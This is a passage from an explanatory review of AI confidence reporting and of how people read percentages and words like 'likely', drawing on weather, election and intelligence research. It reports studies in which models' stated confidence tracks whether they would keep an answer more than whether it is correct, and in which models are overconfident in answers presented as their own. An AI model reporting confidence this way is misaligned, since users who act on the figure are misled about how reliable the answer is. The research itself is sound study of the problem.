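A model that claimed 100% confidence every time would get the figures in the middle column. With 63% of answers right, its calibration error and Brier score would both be 0.37, and its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. The Brier term removed nearly all of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

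On six other sets of questions, the gain was smaller. The calibration error was 0.46 with the ordinary reward, 0.40 for the untrained base model and 0.21 with the Brier term. An average gap of 21 percentage points is still large for a user acting on the number. The six sets cover general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and science, and none tests facts that changed after the model's cutoff. The method also needs a known answer to compute each reward, which a developer can get for last year's officeholders but not for a neighbour's salary. The results therefore show that training can make a small model's stated probabilities better calibrated on familiar kinds of question.

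### Reported confidence and the decision to keep an answer

Users naturally take a model's reported confidence as an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Kumaran, at Google DeepMind, tested this assumption with a procedure adapted from experiments on decision-making in rodents and primates. A model first answered a question, then separately rated its confidence, either as a number from 0 to 100 or on a scale of labelled levels. The prompts for these steps did not mention a later decision. The model then saw its answer again and chose whether to release it to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know".

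Kumaran used AUROC, the measure of discrimination from the first section, to compare how well the rating predicted whether the answer was correct and whether the model would keep it. Four of the systems answered without written reasoning: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning turned off. The other four wrote out their reasoning first: GPT-oss-120B, Kimi K2 Think, a preview version of Gemini Flash 3, and Qwen 3 235B again, with reasoning turned on. The questions came from four benchmarks, including SimpleQA and the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam.

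The models' confidence ratings predicted whether they would keep an answer better than whether it was correct, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and rating format. Token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two. In the four systems without reasoning, token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68. Gemma 4's ratings were almost useless on one benchmark, where it gave a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time.

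This gap could arise if the rating were only a rough estimate of correctness. If the model kept every answer rated above 60, for example, the rating would perfectly predict which answers it kept, but would predict correctness only as well as the estimate allowed. To test this, Kumaran removed from the labelled ratings whatever they shared with the token probabilities. If the ratings were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should predict nothing. In the systems without reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model would keep the answer (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether the answer was right (0.49, where 0.5 is chance).

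Measurements inside Gemma 4 support the same conclusion. A simple classifier could predict whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94, using its internal activity just after it had answered and before any mention of abstaining. A similar classifier that predicted whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66.

The gap is well established, since it appeared in both kinds of model and under two wordings of the prompt. The explanation that ratings contain a separate component tied to commitment is better supported for models without reasoning. In reasoning models, token probabilities are a poor measure of the evidence, and the ratings identified correct answers better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. The ratings were also somewhat informative about correctness throughout. A user who reads "90%" learns something about whether the answer is right,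 but more about whether the model would withdraw it if given the chance.

### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. They showed each of their six tuned models an MMLU question with one of its four options as the answer. In one version the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, and in the other it appeared in the user's turn. They then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

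On average, models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own than when it came from the user. The gap was 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". For stated percentages, the gap varied widely between models, from under 2 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 35 in Qwen3 30B. Models were better calibrated when the answer came from the user, because their lower confidence was closer to the actual accuracy.

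The design somewhat exaggerates the problem compared with ordinary use. The team presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so three quarters of these answers were wrong, and many were ones the model would not have chosen. The extra confidence may arise partly because the model tends not to contradict earlier text in the assistant's turn. But the answer is also already in the assistant's turn when a user receives it and then asks "How sure are you?" The team's remedy is to present the answer as the user's when asking for confidence. Someone could do this by opening a new conversation and writing "I think the official is still in office. How likely is that to be right?" The experiments suggest that the figure would often be lower and closer to the truth, though they covered only models of up to 70 billion parameters and questions with fixed answers.

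### Making the words match the confidence

A reply is a *faithful expression* of uncertainty if its wording matches the model's internal confidence. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, measure that confidence by agreement among repeated samples. They score a claim as 1 minus the difference between this confidence and the certainty its wording conveys. If the confidence is 0.55 and the wording conveys a certainty of 0.95, the score is 0.60.

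Wording that is faithful to a model's confidence can still be wrong. If an official resigned after the training text ends, and ten samples all state that the official is in office, "certainly" is faithful but misleading. Faithfulness compares the stated probability only with the model's own confidence, so calibration is needed to compare it with the facts.

To train for faithfulness, the team had the model answer each of 5,654 factual questions ten times and measured its confidence in each answer by how often the others contradicted it. They then chose a hedge to match that confidence, such as "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70 and "certain" for above 0.90. Another language model rewrote the sentence to include the hedge, and the team trained the original model on the results. Unlike the Brier reward, this method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because the training target comes from the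 model's own samples.

The models were OLMo2 7B, OLMo2 13B and Tülu3 8B, all small and open. The team averaged the overall score over bands of confidence, so a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence gets about 0.5. All three models started at 0.52 or 0.53. Prompting them to express uncertainty raised their scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59, while training raised them to 0.79 for OLMo2 7B, 0.78 for OLMo2 13B and 0.71 for Tülu3 8B. The 13B model did almost as well on two other sets of questions, and its accuracy fell by between 0.5 and 3.6 percentage points.

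Some of the trained replies are odd. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the 13B model replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did. The hedge matches the low agreement among its samples, but a person in that position would say they didn't know. The scores also assume that readers give "likely" and "possible" the same probabilities as the table from which the team took its hedges. If a reader takes "likely" to mean 85%, a reply can score perfectly for faithfulness and still give that reader the wrong probability.

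## What readers think a percentage refers to

A well-trained model can state a probability close to how often it is right, but a reader who remembers the number exactly can still misunderstand it by taking it as a percentage of the wrong thing. "About 70%" doesn't specify what the 70% is of. In the example of the official, a reader could think it means that the answer is right in 70% of cases like this one, that 70% of the details in the reply are correct, or that 70% of the sources agree.

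### A 30% chance of rain

In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in public places in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Participants chose the most and the least appropriate of three readings: it will rain tomorrow in 30% of the region, it will rain tomorrow for 30% of the time, or it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow.

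Meteorologists mean the last of these, that at least a trace of rain follows three out of ten days with weather like today's. The other two readings imply that rain is certain. Someone who reads 30% as a share of the time expects about seven hours of rain on a day that will probably stay dry.

| City | Participants | Rain probabilities in the mass media | Most common reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | Since 1965 | Days, about two thirds |
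| Amsterdam | 117 | Since 1975 | Time |
| Berlin | 219 | Since the late 1980s | Time |
| Milan | 203 | Only on the internet | Time |
| Athens | 108 | None | Time |

About a quarter of the New Yorkers chose time and a few chose region. In each European city, only between a fifth and a third chose days, and people most often picked it as the least appropriate reading. "A percentage of days is most absurd," one person in Milan told the researchers. When participants explained the forecast in their own words, some mentioned quantities that were not on the list. Several in New York and Berlin thought it meant that three in ten meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin thought it meant that 30 out of 100 clouds would be black.

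Familiarity with the forecasts made little difference. Amsterdam had had them for 27 years when the survey took place in 2002, yet the days reading was still unpopular there. People who had lived with the forecasts for more of their lives chose it somewhat more often, but the correlation was only 0.2.

The European figures may overstate the confusion. There is only one tomorrow, so "30% of the days like tomorrow" is an odd phrase, and someone who understood the forecast could have rejected it for that reason. Many participants restated the forecast as "a 3 in 10 chance", which doesn't show whether they understood it. The survey does show that people can take a plain percentage to refer to quite different things, and that they seldom notice they are filling in the reference themselves.

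A user who read the assistant's 70% as a share of time would assume that the official is in office and that the number describes something else, perhaps how much of the term the official will serve. They would not consider the 30% chance of writing to the wrong person. A user who reasoned like the people who imagined a vote among meteorologists would conclude that the assistant had consulted sources and that seven in ten of them named the official.

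### Chance of winning and share of the vote

Election forecasts invite a particular mistake, because a candidate's chance of winning and share of the vote are both percentages, and both describe the same candidate. The two can be far apart. If v is the projected vote share in a two-candidate race and s is the standard deviation of the likely error in that projection, both in percentage points, then

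chance of winning = Φ((v − 50) / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an error of 4.4 points, a candidate on 55% of the vote has a chance of about 87%. Halve the error and the same 55% gives about 99%.

*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) described an invented US Senate race to 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel. Participants shared the views of candidate A but not candidate B. They saw candidate A's projected vote share, the corresponding chance of winning, or both, and then estimated both quantities. The table gives the average answers for the strongest version of candidate A.

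| What participants saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they reported |
|---|---|---|
| "55% of the vote" | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| "87% chance of winning" | 64.6% | 69.9% |

The same race looked like a narrow lead to people shown a vote share of 55% and a large one to people shown an 87% chance of winning. People who had just read "87%" also reported a chance 17 points lower than that. Half of those shown a vote share also saw a two-point margin of error. Taken at face value, 55% plus or minus two points means an almost certain win, but showing the margin did not change people's estimates.

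Some participants clearly confused the chance of winning with the vote share. Among those who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6% gave a vote share within one point of it, compared with 0.6% of those who never saw that number. This confusion explains only part of the error. If 8.6% of people had answered 87 and everyone else 56.5, the average would have been about 59, roughly a third of the way from 56.5 to 64.6. Most of the other participants may have known that the two numbers differ but not how to convert one into the other. Overall, 38% of participants gave the same figure for both questions, although this includes 17% who answered 50 to each and may just have thought the race was close.

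Suppose a user asks an assistant about next year's election and is told "about 70%" for the governing party. In a two-party race with the error used above, that corresponds to 52.3% of the vote. A user who reads 70% as a vote share will expect a landslide, and will probably think the assistant was badly wrong if the party wins by four or five points. If the party loses, they will think the assistant overestimated its vote share by more than 20 points, when it had actually given the loss a 30% chance.

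### How users read an AI's confidence

An AI's confidence is harder to picture than rain or votes, and there is less evidence about how people read it. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight US users for an hour each in March 2025. (A later section covers the paper's survey and experiment, which measured trust and perceived accuracy.) The interviewees saw mock-ups of a chatbot conversation about a medication's side effects. The version with percentages showed 85% confidence for one reply and 30% for another. Other versions used labels such as "high" or put the confidence into words.

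All eight participants wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the proportion of the answer that was right, or the proportion that came from the cited source. One participant, a 17-year-old, thought it suggested that the reply was "100% accurate to what the source said". Another thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between interpretations during a single interview, apparently without noticing.

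Suppose an assistant with no search tool answers that an official is still in office, took up the post in 2023 and reports to the prime minister. It marks the reply "70% confidence".

| How the user reads 70% | What the user would infer |
|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | The official may well have left. This is a sound inference if the number is calibrated. |
| The share of the answer that is right | Something in the reply is wrong, but it may be only the date |
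| Fidelity to a source | The assistant had a page to work from, and the user could find it |
| Proof of checking | The assistant has looked this up, so there is no need to visit the ministry's website |

The last of these probably does the most harm. Users who think the assistant has already checked the ministry's website have no reason to take a minute to check it themselves, as a 30% chance of error should prompt them to do. Warren and colleagues make the same point about a reading of 85%. However, the participant who mentioned double-checking was talking about high confidence, and 70% might not have seemed high enough to have that effect.

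The fidelity reading is wrong in a different way, because an answer can match its source exactly and still be false. An assistant that copied an 18-month-old page word for word would score 100% for fidelity, even if the official had resigned a year ago.

Eight interviews can show that a reading exists but give very little evidence of how common it is. If one user in twenty holds another reading, a random sample of eight will include none of those users about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). The eight interviewees were also not a random sample. All were between 16 and 29 years old, used AI at least weekly, and were reacting to someone else's medical question.

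The mock-ups may also have suggested some of the participants' answers. One expressed high confidence with the words "reliable sources agree", and another included a pop-up explaining that the rating depended on the quality of the sources. Participants who saw either one had a reason to connect confidence with sources, and some may have switched readings because the mock-up changed. The mock-ups had less influence on two other readings, that the percentage shows the answer was checked and that it gives the share of the answer that is right. The latter resembles reading a rain forecast's percentage as the share of the region or of the time that will have rain.

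### Ignorance and chance

Even a user who correctly takes the 70% as a chance has to decide what kind of chance it is. Psychologists make a distinction similar to the philosophers' one between evidential and physical probability, described in the first section. They call uncertainty *epistemic* if it comes from missing knowledge about something knowable, and *aleatory* if it comes from randomness. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) opens with Barack Obama's decision to raid a compound in Pakistan that intelligence agents thought was Osama bin Laden's home. Obama later called it "a 55/45 situation". Bin Laden was either living there or not, so the uncertainty was epistemic.

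Many other cases are mixed, such as tonight's football match, where we can know which team is stronger but not how the ball will bounce.

Whether a percentage refers to a settled fact or a random outcome affects what a person should do next. It makes sense to look for more information about a settled fact, but someone facing a random outcome can only prepare for both possibilities. A user who thinks the official's position is shaky may wait to see what happens instead of looking up the answer. Someone who makes the opposite mistake about next year's election might keep asking different assistants, believing that one of them must have the answer.

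### "I am sure" and "there is a chance"

English has two natural ways to put a number on a belief, and people do not use them interchangeably. In *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016) proposed that people use confidence statements, such as "I am 70% sure", when their uncertainty comes from ignorance, and likelihood statements, such as "I think there is a 70% chance", when it comes from randomness.

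They first looked at how people write, and found 965 statements of uncertainty in two years of the *New York Times* that used words from one family or the other. Likelihood words made up 71% of those about future events, but only about 46% of those about the past or present. Writers and speakers also preferred "sure" and "confident" for things they could influence. After the analysis accounted for this influence and for the basis of the prediction, the timing of the event no longer made a reliable difference, so the fact that an event is in the past does not by itself lead people to say "I am sure".

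When 154 students chose whether "sure" or "chance" sounded more natural for a range of events, the kind of uncertainty had a modest effect. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of how knowable an event seemed raised the choice of "sure" by about three percentage points. How probable the event seemed mattered much more. Students who picked "sure" then filled in 75% on average, while those who picked "chance" filled in 53%. "I am 30% sure" is unusual wording, and a reader might take "sure" as a sign of a high probability before considering the number.

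The study most relevant to readers gave 128 students pairs of speakers who stated the same probability for the same event, one using "sure" and the other "chance". The students decided which speaker was more likely to have had a given thought. In one pair, both speakers were 80% confident that a basketball team had won the night before, and 85% of students matched "I am 80% sure" with trying to recall the result from the newspaper. In another pair, about whether a man named Chip had worn a vest the previous week, 92% linked "sure" with having seen Chip that week and "chance" with how often he wears vests, as predicted. Agreement on other pairs was lower, down to 61%. These figures are for the 105 students who never gave both thoughts to the same speaker, and the full group showed the same pattern.

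The assistant therefore has no good phrase for the official's case. If it writes "I am 70% sure the official is still in office", a user who reasons like these students will suppose that it half remembers something about this particular person. The 70% may, however, come only from how often such officials are replaced and how old the training text is. "There is a 70% chance" conveys that kind of reasoning better, since students linked it with how often things happen, but it also suggests that the outcome is random and therefore still open. Both implications usually hold in human conversation, but here the assistant is using a frequency to estimate a settled fact.

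It is less clear how strongly a reader would pick up either signal from a single reply. The students had to choose between the two phrases side by side, which draws attention to a difference they might otherwise have missed. A later test suggests that the effect is much smaller without a forced choice. Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, asked 192 people to rate eight sentences, all giving an 80% probability of rain the next day. Switching from "sure" or "certain" to "chance" or "probability" moved the rating by 0.13 points on a four-point scale, which ran from "most of the current signs point to rain" to how often it rains after such signs.

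The same test found that removing the speaker from the sentence had a much larger effect. When "I am 80% sure" became "it is 80% sure", or "I'd say there is an 80% chance" became "there is an 80% chance", ratings moved by a full point on another four-point scale, from personal opinion towards objective facts, calculation or consensus. As Fox and Ülkümen point out, the sizes of the two effects aren't strictly comparable, because the scales measure different things and people may find one easier to use. Still, a reader seems far more likely to notice whether the sentence begins with "I am" or "There is" than whether it contains "sure" or "chance".

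This fits five earlier studies by the psychologists Erik Løhre and Karl Halvor Teigen, which the comment discusses. They compared "I am X% certain" with impersonal forms such as "It is X% certain" and "There is an X% probability". People regarded the personal form as more variable, less trustworthy and a better guide to what the speaker thought, and the impersonal forms as more objective and reliable. Two of the studies changed only the opening words and kept "certain", so the opening must have an effect of its own. Two others changed both the opening and the noun, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

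*How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted* (Løhre and Teigen, 2020) reports a later experiment with 259 people, who accepted "It is uncertain" from a decision maker more readily than "I am uncertain". But they did accept personal uncertainty as a reason to postpone a decision and gather more information.

An assistant that writes "There is a 70% chance that the official is still in office" may therefore seem to be reporting a measurement, as a weather service would. The user might infer that the matter is in doubt for everyone, even though a clerk at the ministry knows the answer. "I am 70% sure" correctly attributes the doubt to the assistant, but it also suggests a memory that the assistant may not have. These studies all concerned human speakers, so it is unclear which wording misleads users more. People may not think of a chatbot as having hunches or memories.

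The phrase can also affect which evidence people use in their own estimates. Ülkümen and colleagues asked 299 students how likely it was that a friend, Tom, had been wearing a cap the day before. Each student read how clearly they remembered seeing the cap and how often Tom wore one. Those who completed "I am __% sure" gave more weight to the memory, and those who completed "there is a __% chance" gave more weight to the habit, though the two groups' average estimates were about the same. Similarly, a user who asks themselves "How sure am I?" after reading the assistant's reply might rely on a vague memory of a headline and neglect how often officials change.

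### Does naming the referent help?

Gigerenzer and colleagues think the confusion about rain forecasts is easy to reduce. They say forecasters should always name the *reference class*, the set of cases to which the percentage belongs. In their suggested wording, forecasters explain that at least a trace of rain follows in three out of ten cases when meteorologists predict a 30% chance of rain, and that the 30% does not refer to how long, where or how much it will rain. They did not test this wording.

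A psychiatrist used to tell patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many patients thought this meant that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. The psychiatrist began saying instead that three to five out of every ten patients have such problems, which seemed to put patients more at ease. The example is a convincing case of the misreading, but there was no comparison group to show how well the new wording worked.

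An earlier survey, which Gigerenzer and colleagues discuss, gives a more mixed picture. In 1980 the meteorologist Allan Murphy and three co-workers offered 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, mostly students, four meanings of a 30% precipitation forecast. Two long, carefully worded options described a 30% chance of rain at any one point in the forecast area, such as the reader's house, and a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the area. Only 3% of participants chose the time reading and 3% the area reading, while 39% chose rain at any one point, which the researchers counted as correct, and 56% chose rain somewhere in the area.

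Those two meanings can give very different probabilities. If three towns each have an independent 30% chance of rain, the chance of rain in at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. When the options spelled out the event, people largely avoided one mistake but disagreed about a detail that the short forecast had left out. The comparison with the later survey is loose because both the samples and the options differed, and people may have chosen the longer options just because they looked more complete.

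Experts can also misstate what a percentage refers to. The Dutch meteorological institute once explained its percentages with a table in which 10–30% meant rain "almost nowhere", which encourages people to read them as shares of the area. A website for the Italian town of Sirmione warned that the percentage doesn't refer to time or area, but then defined it as the chance of rain somewhere in the region. The US National Weather Service defines it as the chance of rain at any given point. Gigerenzer and colleagues take the answers from Milan as a sign that such Italian websites had little effect, but nothing indicates that the people stopped in the street had read them.

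The election study is closer to a proper test because it assigned people to formats at random. Showing the vote share next to the chance of winning reduced the proportion of people who gave the chance of winning as the vote share from 8.6% to 2.1%. People who see both numbers can tell that they are different quantities. However, participants who saw both were less accurate about the chance of winning than those who saw only that number, because their answers moved closer to 50%.

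Practice and payment may do more to help people tell a probability from a vote share. Westwood and colleagues also ran an election game with 1,171 people, who read instructions and examples, answered comprehension questions and could win or lose a few dollars over five rounds. After each round they reported the vote share and the probability they had seen. Among those who gave valid answers, 161 got the probability wrong once and 36 more than once, so most could distinguish the two. The researchers mention the payments, the immediate feedback and the wording as possible reasons, since the game asked about "probability" and the survey about "likelihood". Users of an AI assistant rarely get this kind of instruction, practice, payment or feedback.

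A wrong definition does not always lead to a wrong decision. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked participants how high the chance of rain would have to be for them to take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The averages were 56% for people who thought the percentage referred to days, 54% for those who thought it referred to time and 51% for those who thought it referred to region. The time reading is nearly harmless for an errand this short, because if it rains for 30% of the day, a randomly chosen moment has a 30% chance of being wet. It would badly mislead someone deciding whether to cancel an outdoor wedding. LeClerc's psychology dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, also cites a small body of research in which non-experts used the probabilities in weather forecasts effectively.

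Warren and colleagues recommend that chatbots explain what a confidence score represents and how the system arrived at it, but their experiment compared kinds of indicator and did not test such explanations. For the official, the assistant could explain the 70% in either of two ways. It could write that about seven in ten officials of this kind are still in their posts after 18 months, which is a base rate that anyone can check against records. Or it could write that about seven in ten of its answers marked 70% turn out to be right. This is closer to what a weather service can claim, because forecasters track how often their rain forecasts come true. An assistant could truthfully make such a claim only if somebody had measured its calibration on questions about facts that may have changed since its cutoff. Without that measurement, the clearer wording would give the user more reason to believe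 an untested number.

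## What "likely" means to people and to models

When an assistant writes "likely" instead of a percentage, the reader has to supply the number as well as work out what event or claim it applies to. Since the 1960s, psychologists have asked people what numbers they attach to such words. More recently, researchers have asked language models the same question, and the results seem to conflict.

### Kent's scale and the pooled averages

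In March 1951, US intelligence analysts concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the CIA office responsible, took the phrase to mean about 65%. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he used the episode to argue for giving such phrases fixed meanings. Members of the office's board had given figures from 20% to 80%, according to Collins's chapter of the same title.

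On Kent's scale, "almost certain" meant 93% (give or take about 6 points), "probable" 75% (±12), "chances about even" 50% (±10) and "probably not" 30% (±10). An assistant whose internal confidence is 55% should write "chances about even", not "probably". Kent chose the ranges by judgement, and they leave some probabilities, such as 15%, without a phrase.

In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, Mosteller and Youtz (1990) collected the average probabilities that people assigned to 52 expressions in 20 studies of students, physicians, science writers and others. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies. Mosteller and Youtz also found a rough rule that "very" halves an expression's distance from the nearer end of the scale, and negation puts it at that same halved distance from the opposite end. If "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points short of 100%, then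 "very likely" means 85% and "unlikely" means 15%.

"Likely" and "unlikely" are therefore not symmetric around 50%, since "likely" means 70% but "unlikely" means 15% rather than 30%. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989), in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found the same asymmetry in most of their pairs, with the positive word closer to 50%. So an assistant can change the reader's probability just by switching between positive and negative wording. On these figures, "likely to be in office" means a 70% chance that the official is still there, while "unlikely to have left" means an 85% chance.

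Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, pooled 21 articles from 1967 to 2018. The average probabilities people gave for 35 expressions ranged from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite". Nobody can answer below zero, so stray answers can only raise the average for "impossible". For 29 of the 35 expressions, results differed between studies by more than chance would explain.

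*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) gives more detail on how much people's interpretations of probability words vary. It reviews studies of laypeople reading mostly medical statements. The last column comes from the few studies that reported individual answers.

| Word | Pooled average | Lowest and highest study average | Individual answers |
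|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 84% | 75–93% | 20–100% |
| Likely | 72% | 66–94% | not reported |
| Probable | 70% | 66–74% | 20–100% |
| Possible | 43% | 37–62% | not reported |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13–27% | 0–85% |
| Rare | 10% | 7–21% | 0–80% |

### Different readers behind one average

"Possible" was the main exception in Mosteller and Youtz's collection. Some people put it near zero, as in "anything is possible", and others near 50%, so an average of about 40% describes hardly any of them.

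People also differ over "likely", though less sharply. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one person who takes it to mean at least 50% and another who takes it to mean at least 75%. Several reviews have found that each person uses such words fairly consistently, though other studies dispute this because context changes how people read them. People agree more on how to rank the words. Vogel and colleagues cite a comparison in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 expressions in much the same order but gave them considerably different numbers.

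The Brier score measures how much error this disagreement adds. Averaged over a group of readers, the added error is the square of the group's bias plus the variance of their readings. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked 924 people to put numbers on words in sentences from US intelligence reports. The standard deviation of their answers was 13 percentage points for "likely" and 21 for "unlikely". If the average reading were exactly right, a test that compared only averages would show no error, but the spread would still add 0.13² ≈ 0.02 to the expected score for "likely" and 0.21² ≈ 0.04 for "unlikely".

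### Definitions that readers override

Some organisations define their probability words in advance. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses "likely" for probabilities above 66% and "unlikely" for those below 33%. "Very likely" means above 90%, and "very unlikely" means below 10%.

The psychologist David Budescu and co-workers gave people sentences from the panel's reports and asked what the words meant. Wintle and colleagues report that in one of these studies, the average best estimate was 54% for "likely" and 44% for "unlikely". Both estimates were closer to 50% than the official definitions allow, and they were only 10 points apart, when the definitions put the two words at least 33 points apart. When readers saw no definitions, about 21% of best estimates fell within the official ranges. A link to the table of definitions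 didn't help (19%), and putting the range in brackets beside the word raised the figure only to 30%. In another of the team's surveys, people opened the link about one time in eight.

The definitions may be part of the problem. "Likely" officially extends to 100%, but a reader could reasonably assume that it stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins. Wintle and colleagues mention a study in which writing "66–100%" instead of ">66%" reduced readers' tendency to shift their estimates towards the middle. Readers' interpretations of the panel's words also varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Someone who doubts a claim may interpret the word as a lower probability than the scientists meant.

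The pull towards 50% is not universal. Wintle and colleagues' participants put "likely" at 73% and "unlikely" at 29% on average, both further from 50% than the midpoints of the ranges in the US intelligence guidelines. Those guidelines define "likely" as 55–80%, while *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists 60–90% for NATO and 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, so a reader who has learned one organisation's scale can still misread another's.

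The mismatch is much larger for the official terms on drug labels. The European Commission defines a "rare" side effect as one affecting between 0.01% and 0.1% of patients. Andreadis and colleagues found that lay people took it to mean 10% on average, at least 100 times the official figure. For "common", which officially means 1–10%, the average was 59%.

An alternative is to base the definitions on how readers already understand the words. Researchers ask people which numbers suit each word, then set the boundary between two neighbouring words at the number people are equally likely to describe with either. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built such a scale for climate reports and found it more effective than the IPCC's. This method corrects a bias that readers share, but it doesn't remove the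 differences between them. It also works badly for very small risks, because people on average take words such as "rare" to mean probabilities much higher than the risks doctors need to describe.

### Same number, opposite direction

Probability words also have a *direction*. Positive phrases such as "a small chance" draw attention to the event happening, and negative ones such as "unlikely" draw attention to its not happening. Two phrases can differ in direction even when people read them as about the same probability. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled human readings of 115 phrases, with "small chance" at 29% and "somewhat unlikely" at 31%.

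An assistant that estimates a 28% chance that the official has left could say "There is a small chance that the official has left" or "It is somewhat unlikely that the official has left." The first phrasing gives the user a reason to check the ministry's website, while the second suggests that the letter can go out as it is.

Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which positive or negative wording changed people's decisions. Almost three times as many participants endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" it would be effective as when told its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probabilities. Researchers who only ask for percentages would miss this effect.

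People may also read "unlikely" as close to "never". The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites research in which people linked the word mostly to outcomes that don't occur. They took an "improbable" exam grade to be one that no student had received, although a grade that a few students had received would have better matched the probability usually attached to the word. A user who reads the word this way could take "unlikely to have left" as a statement that the official is still there.

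### The number a model gives to a word

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested 94 people and ten models on 14 expressions of uncertainty. In a typical item, Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets, and the person or model has to judge how probable Maria thinks this is. Neither could know whether the statement was true, so they had to rely on the word "likely". The team scored each answer by the share of people who had given the same number. Seven of the ten models scored higher than the average person because their answers stayed close to the most common human answer. The two weakest, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B, did not consistently give higher numbers to more confident words.

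The team then used general-knowledge statements, some true and some false. For the same word, six of the better models gave a number that was 7 points lower on average when the statement was false, and the gap reached 49.5 points for "possible". People's answers shifted much less. The models were supposed to report the speaker's confidence, but their answers also reflected what they had learned about the subject.

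In one demonstration, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages that both called a finding "probable". Its headline on human-caused climate change said scientists "conclude" it is happening, while its headline on vaccines and autism said the study "suggests" a "possible link". Here the model's knowledge moved the wording closer to the truth, but outdated knowledge could move it further away. If a user pastes in a news report that an official has "probably" resigned, a model trained on text from when the official was still in office might weaken that word in its summary. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

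A study in *npj Complexity* by Zhisheng Tang, Ke Shen and Mayank Kejriwal seems less favourable to the models. Ballon's *When "Probably" Isn't Enough* (2026) describes how the team had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA models and ERNIE-4.0 assign probabilities to 17 phrases in dozens of scenarios. The models differed significantly from people on 13 of the phrases. GPT-4 often put "likely" at about four fifths, while people put it at about two thirds. The two agreed closely on extreme phrases such as "almost certain".

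*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, from August 2026, reports close agreement instead. It covers 19 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and compares the probabilities they gave for 11 phrases with Mosteller and Youtz's averages. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at 51% and people at 37%.

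These two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. One counted significant differences, including small ones, while the August study judged agreement by how closely the two sets of averages track each other. Both found that models give somewhat higher numbers than people do. In the August study, the numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96 for models and 85 for people. A reader who takes "unlikely" in the human way will therefore end up a few points below the model's number for it. That gap is small compared with the 21-point spread among readers of the same word.

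The August study also tested whether a model's words and numbers agree. It gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and in a separate query asked what number that word represents. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points, and four small models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3 8B, did slightly worse than that. For models like these, the number they give for a word is a poor guide to when they would use it.

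### How often a model is right when it uses the word

Duan and colleagues estimated what hedges mean in models' answers from how often those answers were right. They had models answer questions in science, medicine and mathematics using hedges from a list. They then fitted a value to each phrase so that the values best predicted which answers were right, using a logarithmic penalty like the one in a model's first stage of training. If each reply contained only one phrase, the fitted value would be the share of right answers among replies that use the phrase. Many replies contain several phrases, so the method averages their values. It also pulls the values of similarly worded phrases towards each other.

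The table gives results for GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

| Phrase | Human reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 92% | 100% |
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |

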